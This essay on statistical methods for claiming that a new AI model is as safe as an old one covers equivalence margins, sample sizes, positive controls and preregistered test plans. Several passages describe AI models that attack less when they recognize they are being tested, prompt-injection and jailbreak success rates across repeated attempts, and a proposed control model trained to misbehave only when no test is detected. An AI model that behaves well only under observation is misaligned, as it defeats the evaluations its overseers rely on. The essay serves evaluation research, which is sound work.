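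An equivalence test protects only against random noise, which widens the confidence interval and makes the test harder to pass. An evaluation that is too easy shrinks the measured difference itself, and can shrink the interval too.

Suppose that two models give harmful help on 6% and 10% of difficult prompts. On 1,000 difficult prompts, they would typically fail 60 and 100 times. The 90% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 6 points, so the models would be far from equivalent at a margin of 2 points. Now suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 prompts are difficult, and that both models refuse all the rest. They would typically fail 12 and 20 times, the interval would run from −0.1 to +1.7 points, and the developer could declare them equivalent. If the developer removed the 800 easy prompts and kept the same answers to the other 200, the interval would become −0.5 to +8.5 points,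 and the models would no longer pass.

A poor grader has a similar effect. Write *s* for the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* for the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If these rates are the same for both models, then

observed difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference.

With *s* = 70% and *f* = 5%, a true difference of 3 points appears as 1.95 points. A test with a large enough sample would wrongly show the models to be equivalent within 2 points, and a larger sample would make this error more likely.

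Tests also become less able to detect differences between models as the models improve, which AI researchers call saturation. OpenAI introduced the difficult conversations in its system cards because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated". For GPT-5.2, it also removed prompts from a test of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) if all its models had consistently handled those prompts safely. Drug regulators similarly let companies test equivalence in patients who are more likely to reveal a difference.

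Removing easy prompts makes a test more sensitive, but a one-point difference in score no longer means the same thing, so a margin set for the original test no longer applies. The shortened test can also miss a new model's failures on prompts that all the old models handled safely.

GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or another source that the model reads. OpenAI took these test cases from the same data it had used for training, and it acknowledges that they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. Two models trained on such data could both score nearly 100% and still differ a lot in how well they resist new attacks.

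Tests of dangerous abilities can also underestimate a model, because some abilities appear only with good elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring them out. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound for this reason. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but two equal lower bounds don't show that two models are alike. If two models both score 30% with weak elicitation, stronger elicitation might raise one to 35% and the other to 70%.

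### Models that recognize a test

A test can also become less sensitive if the model recognizes it. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

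Suppose two models never attack when they recognize a test. The old model recognizes 20% of tests and attacks in 10% of the others, so its measured attack rate is 8%. The new model recognizes 60% of tests and attacks in 18% of the others, so its measured attack rate is 7.2%. The new model scores slightly better, even though it is almost twice as likely to attack when it believes the situation is real.

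Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test may not make two models' results comparable, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The remaining runs may also differ from the excluded ones, for example by containing the most realistic scenarios, and the two models would then no longer face the same test.

### A model that should fail

Laboratories routinely check that an assay still works by including a positive control. In the Ames test, this is a chemical known to cause mutations. If it doesn't produce extra revertants, the laboratory distrusts the whole run, however clean the other results look.

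Some drug trials have three groups, who get the new drug, the old drug or a placebo. The European Medicines Agency considers this the best design scientifically, because researchers can check whether the old drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it doesn't, the trial can't be trusted to compare the two drugs either. The design is often unethical, since some patients go without a treatment that works. AI developers rarely face this problem, because they can give the same prompts to a model they know is less safe, such as an early version with less safety training, and nobody has to use its answers.

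The control should be only moderately worse than the reference model. A model with no safety training would fail so often that even a crude test would detect it, which wouldn't show whether the test can detect differences of 2 points. But a control that is only 2 points worse is easy to miss by chance. If the reference model fails on 3% of 1,000 prompts, a difference test has about a 63% chance of detecting a control that fails on 5%, and about a 98% chance of detecting one that fails on 7%.

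The developer should also check the size of the gap, as the regulators do. In the example with 800 easy prompts, suppose a control gives harmful help on 14% of the 200 difficult prompts and the reference model on 6%. The control would fail on 28 of the 1,000 prompts and the reference model on 12. That difference is statistically significant, which would suggest that the test works, but a gap of 1.6 percentage points when the developer had reason to expect 8 would reveal the problem.

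A control can be too small to be useful. In the comparison of question formats, Gringras included 10 factual questions as a control, since the format was not supposed to affect their scores. The scores differed by only 1 point, but with so few questions the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15 points. Gringras accepts that this doesn't establish equivalence. The interval doesn't rule out a general shift three times as large as the 4.8-point gap on BBQ.

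When a company can't include a placebo group, the European Medicines Agency expects it to compare the old drug's results with those from earlier trials, including how much they varied and how much data went missing. A developer can do the same by running the reference model again under its old settings. If the score differs from the earlier one by more than chance would explain, something about the test has changed. This takes less work than adding a control, but it wouldn't catch a test that could never detect differences between models.

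An old, unsafe model is a poor control for checking whether an evaluation can catch a model that recognizes tests, because the old model may fail to recognize the test and misbehave openly. A better control would be a copy of the new model that the developer has trained to behave badly only when it detects no sign of a test. If this copy gets the same score as the unmodified new model, the evaluation can't support a claim that the new model is as safe as the old one.

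## How much testing does a claim of equal safety need?

When two evaluation runs measure the same thing, the developer can estimate how many cases it needs before running the test, based on the margin and how often it expects one model to fail a prompt that the other passes. A few hundred cases can be enough for a common failure and a wide margin, but a rare harm can take millions.

### One comparison on shared prompts

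The earlier calculations for the two invented models treated their answers as separate samples. If both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt, which is often more precise. The reference model still fails on 30 prompts and the new one on 35. Prompts where both models fail or both pass cancel out of the difference in failure rates, so the uncertainty comes only from prompts where exactly one model fails. The share of such prompts is called the discordance.

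| Both models fail | Only the reference model fails | Only the new model fails | Discordance | 90% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35 | 6.5% | −0.8 to +1.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 4.5% | −0.6 to +1.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 2.5% | −0.3 to +1.3 |

The scores are the same in every row, but with a margin of 1.5 points the models pass only in the last one.

To find the sample size, give each prompt a score of +1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the reference model fails, and 0 if the results match. The average score is the difference in failure rates. If the models are equally safe overall, the variance of a single score equals the discordance, p_d, because the squared score is 1 when the results differ and 0 when they match. With *n* prompts, the standard error is therefore

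SE = √(p_d / *n*)

For a non-inferiority claim at the 5% level, the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors must be below the margin. When the models are equally safe, the observed difference stays below 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For 80% power, the margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p_d / Δ² ≈ 6.2 × p_d / Δ²

A claim of equivalence also fails if the new model looks too much safer, so the observed difference has to stay close to zero on both sides. It stays within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time, and the formula becomes

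*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p_d / Δ² ≈ 8.6 × p_d / Δ²

Both formulas divide by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts. With a discordance of 2.5%, the developer would need:

| Margin | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 390 | 540 |
| 1 point | 1,550 | 2,140 |
| 0.5 points | 6,200 | 8,600 |
| 0.25 points | 24,700 | 34,300 |

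The half-point margin came from asking how many extra harmful answers people would accept. If the models answered separate sets of prompts, showing non-inferiority within half a point would take about 14,400 prompts per model instead of 6,200 shared ones.

Showing equal safety takes a larger test when the new model is in fact slightly worse. If it is half a point worse and the margin is 1 point, it is only half a point inside the margin, so the developer needs about as many prompts as for an equally safe model with a half-point margin.

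### Where the discordance comes from

People can set a margin by judging how much harm is acceptable, but they have to measure the discordance. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median discordance was 12.0% and the median difference in score was 2.2 points. The ratio of discordance to score difference was just over five both for older models compressed by hobbyists and for newer ones from a single company, although compression changed only about a third as many results in the newer models.

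A test's difficulty is a poor predictor of its discordance. GPQA, a very hard science test, had a median discordance of 4.8%, while MMLU, a broader test on which the models scored higher, had 14.0%. A claim of equivalence with the same margin therefore needs about three times as many questions on MMLU as on GPQA. Many of the tests in the collection were too small to support any conclusion. At a margin of 2 points, 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

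Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and found a discordance of 17.66%. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would require 2,730 problems. A single run on 1,000 problems could not have shown this equivalence even if the two scores had been identical, because the 90% interval would have extended 2.2 points in each direction.

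The figure of 2,730 is too low for that claim. Appendix E.1 of Singh's paper correctly uses 1.645 for the error rate of a two-sided equivalence test, but it uses 0.84 for the power, which suits a one-sided claim. With 2,730 problems and no true difference, each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time. They almost never fail together, so at least one fails about 40% of the time, and the power is about 60%. Reaching 80% power requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the sample size to about 3,780 problems. Singh's other sample sizes for equivalence need the same 39% increase, but they are right as they stand for a developer that only wants to show non-inferiority.

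The correction doesn't change Singh's conclusions about published claims. Assuming typical discordance, only one of the 11 claims that Singh could assess numerically had too few test items for a 2-point margin.

Two models from different generations probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy, so a developer of new models shouldn't simply borrow Singh's rates. It can measure how often two earlier models disagree. It can also count the disagreements partway through the test, without checking which model failed, and add prompts if there are more disagreements than it planned for.

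### Repeated runs are not new prompts

Running the same prompt again adds less information than running a new one. For its September system card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time and the older Mythos 5 refused 90.7%. Anthropic calls these rates comparable.

If the 610 results were independent, the 95% interval for the refusal rate would be about ±2.3 percentage points. If all ten runs of a prompt always gave the same result, there would really be only 61 results, and the interval would be about ±7.4 points. The usual correction for cases in between is

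effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 610 runs are worth about 111 independent ones. Repeats do make the result more precise for those 61 requests, but the developer usually wants to say something about requests that weren't in the test.

### Rare harms

Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of cases, and the developer wants 80% power to show that the new model's failure rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points higher. With separate samples, the variance 2*p*(1 − *p*) replaces the discordance, where *p* is the failure rate, and the developer needs about 12,350 independent cases per model. The formula is rough because each model would fail only about 12 times, and a method designed for small counts would need somewhat more cases. Testing both models on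 the same prompts reduces the number of cases needed only if they tend to fail on the same ones.

Even a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows the failure rate to double here. An absolute margin like this one limits the extra failures per 100 cases, whereas a relative margin limits the ratio between the two failure rates. The table shows how many cases per model a non-inferiority claim needs with relative margins.

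| Failure rate of both models | Rate may at most double | Rate may rise by half | Rate may rise by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 12,350 | 49,400 | 198,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 million | 4.9 million | 19.8 million |

With a relative margin, the number of failures matters more than the number of cases. Whatever the failure rate, the developer needs to see about 12 failures from each model to rule out a doubling of that rate, about 50 to rule out a rise by half, and about 200 to rule out a rise by a quarter.

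If the developer instead used the half-point margin from the earlier example for a harm with a rate of 0.1%, roughly 1,000 cases per model would be enough, but the new model could fail six times as often and still count as non-inferior. People accepted half a point because it meant 5,000 extra harmful answers a year of an ordinary kind, and they would hardly accept 5,000 more that help somebody make a biological weapon. An absolute margin is still the better starting point because the amount of harm depends on the number of failures, but each kind of harm needs its own margin. Also reporting the ratio of the failure rates would show readers if a small-looking margin permits a large increase.

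Anthropic's safety filters send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. In a prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's September card, attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in 4 of 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Anthropic calls these success rates comparable and says that switching models doesn't make its system less robust on this test.

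That is reasonable in absolute terms. If the runs were independent, the older model's rate is very unlikely to be more than 0.3 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1's. In relative terms, five successful attacks are too few to show much, and the 90% interval runs from about a thirtieth of Fable 5.1's rate to six times that rate. The older model may also have had easier cases, because most hand-overs happened in coding tasks, while most successful attacks happened when the model was operating a computer through its screen.

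### When a test finds no failures

A developer that finds no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, about 3/*n*, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had declined all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. By this rule, its true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 1.0%. In the September card, Anthropic reports a score of 99.67% for Mythos 5.1, which corresponds to one failure, with an error of ±0.66%. It reports 100% for Opus 5 and gives no error estimate, probably because the usual formula estimates the error from the spread of the results, and identical results have no spread. Some uncertainty remains after 300 results without a failure, but a reader could easily take the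 missing estimate to mean that there is none.

If neither of two models fails in 300 cases, the developer can say that the new model's failure rate is at most about 1 percentage point higher. The developer can't make any claim about the ratio of the two rates, because the data are compatible with any ratio between two very small rates.

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Even a model that fails half that often has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure, so a developer that plans for zero failures will probably see at least one. If the model does pass all 3,000, a million similar requests a year could still produce up to 1,000 failures.

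*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that users often send orders of magnitude more queries than testers do, so tests can miss failures even if the test queries are typical. Its method gives each test query a continuous measure of risk instead of a pass or fail, and projects how that measure grows with the number of queries. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ordinary sampling would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to rule out a rate higher than one in a billion.

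That second paper uses importance sampling. Researchers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require training a second model. Researchers sample only from the original model, but regularly shift effort toward unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activity.

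These two methods can make the calculation practical, but they mostly estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. A developer also needs to know how often users send such prompts. The methods can also miss a type of failure entirely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or waste auditors' time. It proposes a way to score such methods that lets people penalize underestimates more heavily and still works when a method returns exactly zero. A developer comparing two models should also check that the method finds failures equally well in both. Otherwise, the new model may look safer because its failures are harder to find.

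### Ten hazard categories

A developer usually tests many kinds of harm. To support a claim that the new model is as safe as the old one in all of them, the new model must pass in every category, just as the EU Code requires a pass on every relevant benchmark. This rule needs no correction for the number of tests, but it greatly reduces statistical power.

Suppose there are ten independent categories, each with 80% power. If the models are equally safe in all of them, the chance that all ten pass is

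0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11%

For an 80% chance that all ten categories pass, each needs a power of about 98%. That takes a little over twice as many cases per category as 80% power does, so the whole claim needs nearly 22 times as many cases as a claim about one category. If each category has only 80% power and the categories are independent, the chance that all ten pass is about 11%. If they aren't independent, for example because a single change in training affects them all, the chance is usually higher, but still at most 80%.

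A developer that claims equal safety only for the categories that passed has to correct for having tested ten. If the new model were worse by exactly the margin in every category, uncorrected tests would still pass at least one category about 40% of the time, and the developer could report that one. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by ten, which increases the cases needed per category by about 90%. The Holm correction is somewhat less demanding. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first failure.

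Correcting for multiple comparisons can decide whether a non-inferiority claim passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares a popular compressed format with the top version of the same coding model, on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. After a Holm correction across four model sizes, the p-value is below 0.001 for the 3-billion-parameter model but 0.051 for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models, so the study can claim non-inferiority for the first but not for the other two. Without the correction, at least one of those two, and probably both, would have passed.

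When the results are clear, the correction makes almost no difference. Choi and colleagues applied it to their comparison of puzzles in English and Korean, and all 12 models still passed; the largest corrected p-value was about 0.0003. They chose a wide margin of 10 points to match the tolerance they had used when setting the puzzles' difficulty.

The sentence that people will quote from a partial claim also has to name the categories, as in "Non-inferior for fraud, hate and self-harm, not shown for weapons." A claim like "Broadly comparable across most categories" isn't useful because a reader can't tell which categories failed.

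### What an average can hide

A developer could test only the average across categories, which needs far fewer cases than testing each category separately. The invented results below show how this can go wrong.

| Category | Old model fails | New model fails | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6% | 4% | −2 |
| Hate | 5% | 4% | −1 |
| Self-harm | 4% | 3% | −1 |
| Weapons | 1% | 5% | +4 |
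| Average | 4% | 4% | 0 |

With enough prompts, the average would pass at any margin, even though the new model helps with weapons five times as often. The average also depends on how many prompts the developer put in each category, so doubling the number of fraud prompts would make the new model look safer than the old one.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "quantitatively comparable" to Mythos 5 in long conversations with a simulated user who tries to steer the model toward harm, but adds in the same sentence that the new model did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic deserves credit for naming these areas, because readers could not have identified them from the average alone. But if the claim is supposed to cover all the areas, three regressions are a good reason to state alongside it how large a regression would be acceptable. Averages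 over several models also hide offsetting changes, as in Gringras's study of scaffolds.

Changes can also offset each other within a single category. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items. They ran every item 50 times on each of three models, 135,000 runs in all, to separate real changes from the randomness of a single answer. An item counts as reliably better or worse if the difference is statistically significant after correction and the chance of a correct answer has moved by at least 20 percentage points. These are the results for the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol:

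| Test | Change in average score, in points | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels at random, at least 95% of the shuffles showed no reliable changes, so chance is a very poor explanation for these figures. The tests measure ability instead of safety, but the average would still do little to reassure a company that depends on one of the items that got worse. The grading method also matters, since nearly all of the decline in following instructions disappeared when a looser grader ignored differences in formatting.

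Testing each item repeatedly shows which results have changed in a stable way, whereas differences between single runs mix stable changes with luck. If both models get an item right half the time, their results will differ in half of all single-run comparisons, even if nothing has changed. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller open models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. However, claims about individual items require many runs. Even with 50 runs per model, 23% of the instruction items were inconclusive at a margin of 20 points.

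Repeating every prompt 50 times would usually be a waste in a safety comparison. The developer could run many different prompts once each to compare the averages, then repeat the ones where the models disagreed to find out which differences are real.

### Attack strength as a dose

Some users try hard to make a model misbehave, and their effort is like the dose in toxicology. A strong poison could look as harmless as a weak one if both were tested only at a single low dose. A developer that tests models with a single attack attempt can likewise miss a difference in safety between them.

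Anthropic's September card shows how often an attacker using prompt injection succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

With one attempt, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are 0.3 points apart, so a large enough test would find them equivalent at a margin of 1 point. With 15 attempts, they are 3.8 points apart. The rate also varies by task. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate is 1.0% overall, but 0.0% for using tools, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen. The attacks come from only 37 scenarios, so all these rates are less precise than you would expect from the number of attacks.

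A developer can't reliably calculate the attack success rate after many attempts from the rate after one. If attempts were independent, Fable 5's rate of 0.6% would grow to about 8.6% after 15 attempts, more than the 6.5% Anthropic measured. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts keep succeeding in the same ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results for all of them. Otherwise, a developer could look at the curves and quote the point where its new model does best.

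Attempts also differ in how much computation they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the attacker's success against computation, and reports how much the attacker needs to succeed half the time. This resembles toxicology's benchmark dose, the dose that causes an agreed amount of harm. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. If a test uses little computation, the categories that need more can look safe simply because the attack stopped too early.

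They also compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. After ten queries, three kinds of attack had these success rates:

| Attack | Original model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a suffix that breaks the model's refusals | 36% | 67% |
| Letting another AI rewrite the request | 98% | 75% |
| Using ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |
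| Average | 73% | 75% |

The averages differ by only 2 points, but the extra training made the model much more resistant to rewritten requests and much less resistant to the suffix attack. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the highest success rate at each level of effort is more informative than the average. By that standard, the safety-trained version is better after ten queries, because its highest success rate is 83%, compared with 98% for the original.

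A developer who wants to claim similarity over a whole range of attacks could test whether the largest gap between the curves in that range is below the margin, as Dette and colleagues do for dose-response curves. The range has to include the level of effort that real attackers are likely to make.

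## What should a safety report fix before the models are compared?

A developer can make nearly all the choices discussed so far, from the margin to the number of attack attempts, before it runs any prompts. If it writes them down and dates them, outsiders can later check whether it kept to them. Makers of medical devices that contain AI already write such plans. In the United States, they can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes how they intend to modify a device after approval. They can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

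According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 version, which this guidance replaced, includes "pre-defined acceptance criteria" in the method. So before a company has an updated model, it decides what results that model needs. AI developers could do the same when they want to claim that a new model is as safe as an old one.

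### A plan for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to replace its chat model. Users send about a million attacked requests a month, meaning requests in which somebody uses a trick to get harmful help. The people the developer consults would accept at most 5,000 extra harmful answers a month, so the margin is

5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 percentage points.

The plan has ten items.

| Item | Entry in the plan | Reason |
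|---|---|---|
| Claim and direction | On attacked requests, the new model gives harmful help less than 0.5 points more often than the reference model | Nobody objects to a safer model, so the test is one-sided |
| Reference model | The January release, stored unchanged and rerun for this test | A score from an old report may come from a different test |
| Measure and prompts | Share of prompts that get a harmful answer on one attempt, for 9,900 prompts sampled at random from the last three months of attacked requests | The margin counts harmful answers in real use, so the prompts have to represent real use |
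| Margin | 0.5 points, from 5,000 answers per million requests. The reference rate is about 3.0%, so this allows a rise of about a sixth | Readers can see the judgement about harm and dispute it |
| Error rate and sample size | 5%, with 80% power if the models are equally safe and disagree on 4% of prompts | A test that is too small can't support the claim |
| Partial or global claim | The claim covers this hazard only. The developer may write "as safe overall" only if the new model passes for all eight hazards | The developer can't generalize from the hazards that went well |
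| Conditions held constant | System prompt, tools, product filters, sampling settings, length limit and grader | Any other difference could cause part of the gap |
| Positive control | An older version that used to fail 2 points more often than the reference must fail at least 1.5 points more often here | If it doesn't, the test may be unable to detect a difference, and the developer makes no claim |
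| Inconclusive result | The January model stays the default, and the new one gets only as much traffic as the result supports | Otherwise the developer could treat "not shown" as a pass |
| Record of changes | A dated log of every amendment and every model version tested | Readers can see which decisions came after the results |

The formula for non-inferiority in the previous section gives the number of prompts:

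*n* = 6.2 × 0.04 / 0.005² ≈ 9,900

With that many prompts, the standard error is about 0.20 points and 1.645 standard errors come to 0.33 points, so the observed difference must be below 0.17 points. The developer can put this in the plan as a count that anyone can check. If the models disagree on 4% of prompts, the new model passes when it gives at most 16 more harmful answers than the reference model.

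The 80% power depends on assumptions that may turn out to be wrong.

| Assumption that changes | Prompts needed for 80% power | Power with 9,900 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 80% |
| The models disagree on 6% of prompts | 14,800 | 65% |
| The developer uses the drug regulators' 2.5% error rate | 12,600 | 70% |
| The new model is really 0.25 points worse | 39,600 | 34% |
| Users send two million attacked requests, so the margin is 0.25 points | 39,600 | 34% |

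The plan can cover the 6% case with a rule for adding prompts if the models' results differ more often than expected. To claim "as safe overall", the developer would need about 20,300 prompts per hazard, assuming all eight hazards have the same margin and discordance and their results are independent.

The plan also has to allow for an imperfect grader. If the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and almost never flags a harmless one, a true difference of 0.5 points will be measured as 0.45. The developer should then test against 0.45, which takes about 12,200 prompts if the discordance is still 4%.

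### What the report prints

The result is a pass if the whole 90% interval lies below 0.5 points, a failure if the whole interval lies above 0.5, and inconclusive if the interval contains 0.5. Here is one example of each, all with 396 disagreements in 9,900 prompts.

| Result | Only the January model gives harmful help | Only the new model does | Difference, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
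| Pass | 194 | 202 | +0.08 | −0.25 to +0.41 |
| Failure | 148 | 248 | +1.01 | +0.68 to +1.34 |
| Inconclusive | 183 | 213 | +0.30 | −0.03 to +0.63 |

After a pass, the report could print:

> On attacked requests, the new model gave harmful help 3.1% of the time and the January model 3.0%. The new model is non-inferior within the margin of 0.5 percentage points we fixed on 3 March. At 95% confidence, it will give at most 4,100 extra harmful answers a month.

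After a failure:

> On attacked requests, the new model gave harmful help 4.0% of the time and the January model 3.0%. The increase is larger than our margin of 0.5 points. If we released the new model to everyone, we would expect between 6,800 and 13,400 extra harmful answers a month.

And after an inconclusive result:

> On attacked requests, the new model gave harmful help 3.3% of the time and the January model 3.0%. We could not determine whether the increase is within our margin of 0.5 points. The increase could be as large as 0.63 points, or 6,300 extra harmful answers a month, so the January model remains the default.

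If a very large test shows that the new model is worse, but by less than the margin, the report should include that finding, because "non-inferior" alone would hide a real decline.

The pass above is fairly close to the margin, so readers should look at the positive control before trusting the result. The European Medicines Agency says that signs of poor assay sensitivity matter most in such borderline cases. It also expects companies to plan the check in the trial protocol and report the outcome. In this plan, the control would fall short of 1.5 points by chance only about 2% of the time, so a shortfall would probably mean something is wrong with the test.

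After the inconclusive result, the developer can still send some requests to the new model. At 0.63 extra harmful answers per 100 attacked requests, it could send up to about 790,000 of the million requests there and stay within 5,000 extra harmful answers. This assumes attackers don't switch models. If they can choose, they will probably move to the one that is easier to break, so the developer should send the new model fewer requests than that maximum.

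The developer might prefer to test another 9,900 prompts and pool the results. If it does this only after an inconclusive first test, and uses the 5% level both times, the risk of wrongly passing a model that is exactly 0.5 points worse rises to about 8%. Testing at the 3% level both times keeps the overall risk at about 5%. An equally safe model would then pass the first test 73% of the time and one of the two tests about 95% of the time. This is a good design for a developer that can run the extra prompts, but the plan has to include it from the start.

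### Who decides how much harm is acceptable?

The plan makes the developer state how many extra harmful answers it will accept, which it wouldn't otherwise have to do. Releasing the model means accepting some number of them, even though nobody knows how many are acceptable and the figure of 5,000 may look falsely precise.

Readers who disagree with the margin can compare the interval with a margin of their own, but the developer must still use the one in its plan.

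The developer should ask people about total harmful answers, because a percentage doesn't show how many there would be. With a million harmful requests a month, a half-point margin permits 5,000 extra harmful answers a month, twelve times as many as in the earlier example with a million requests a year. If traffic doubles after the release, 5,000 answers is only a quarter of a point, and a test that used the half-point margin no longer supports the claim that the increase is below 5,000 a month.

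A more serious objection is that developers would choose lenient margins, since these require fewer prompts and could let a worse model pass. Doubling the margin to 1 point would cut the test from 9,900 prompts to about 2,500. An independent body could set the margin instead, much as the FDA reviews a device company's acceptance criteria before the company relies on them.

An outside body that sets the margin may be slow or give in to lobbying, and it doesn't know how many attacked requests the developer receives. One option is to split the job. The developer discloses its traffic to an auditor, the outside body decides how many extra harmful answers are tolerable, and the margin is that number divided by the number of attacked requests. This way the developer has no say in the value judgement, and the outside body doesn't have to guess the traffic.

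A sealed plan is a cheaper protection. The developer deposits its plan with somebody else before the test, and that person publishes it with the results. Gringras, who registered the 2-point margin for the scaffolding study in this way, calls such registration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. It costs almost nothing, but a determined developer could get around it:

- It could deposit ten plans with different margins and open the one that fits. The registry therefore has to publish how many plans it holds.
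- It could look at the scores of a nearly finished model before writing the plan. It should seal the plan before it runs any version of the new model on the test.
- It could test one candidate after another until one passes. As with ten hazard categories, ten tries can raise the risk of a false pass to about 40%. The log of versions tested is there to reveal this.

Sealing a plan proves when the developer chose its margin, but it doesn't make a lenient margin any stricter. Regulators later found the margins in some drug trials too wide, even though those trials had fixed them in advance. So for severe harms, having an independent party set the margin matters much more than sealing it. For a minor update, a sealed plan that states how the margin was derived is probably enough.

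### Which prompts, and who gets to see them?

A margin stated as a number of harmful answers assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will send. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use statistical models to estimate how a language model would perform on a wider population of questions than those in the test. The developer needs such an estimate to convert a test score into harmful answers per month.

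Random sampling from real traffic mostly solves this problem, but the developer can only sample the attacked requests it recognizes. If it relies on an automatic filter, the sample will miss attacks that the filter doesn't catch, and these may well be the most successful ones. People should also read a random sample of the traffic that the filter lets through. Attack methods change too, so a sample from the last three months may not represent the next three. The developer could check this after release by comparing the actual number of harmful answers with the 4,100 in its report. The FDA may similarly require device companies to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its change control plan.

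Publishing the plan might encourage developers to tune their models to the test, most obviously by training on the prompts or close copies of them. The remedy is to publish the margin and keep the prompts secret, preferably with an outside evaluator. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asked for test data that is never used in training and generally comes from different sites than the training data. In July 2026, NIST started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The program will initially focus on models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so it doesn't yet solve the problem for safety claims.

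Secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from using up the margin. A developer allowed to lose half a point of safety can give up 0.4 points for a model that users like better. Such a model would pass only about 13% of the time with 9,900 prompts, but almost half the time with 100,000. Whoever sets the margin should assume that developers will eventually use all of it, and choose one where the full loss would be acceptable.

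### Five releases later

If each release is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last, five releases could raise a model's failure rate from 3% to almost 13%, even though each one was correctly reported as "non-inferior". In the invented case, five releases that were each half a point worse would together add 25,000 harmful answers a month, while the people consulted agreed to 5,000.

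Drift of this size is unlikely when tests are small. With a 2-point margin and just enough prompts for 80% power, a release that is 1 point worse than the one before passes only about a third of the time, and five such releases in a row would all pass about 0.5% of the time. With ten times as many prompts, each would pass 99% of the time, and all five would pass about 95% of the time, for a total loss of 5 points. Larger tests make steady drift easier because a release can be closer to the margin and still be likely to pass.

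The developer can prevent this by comparing every release with the same reference model. The fifth release then has to be within 2 points of the original, whatever the releases in between scored. The plan therefore requires the developer to store the January model and rerun it.

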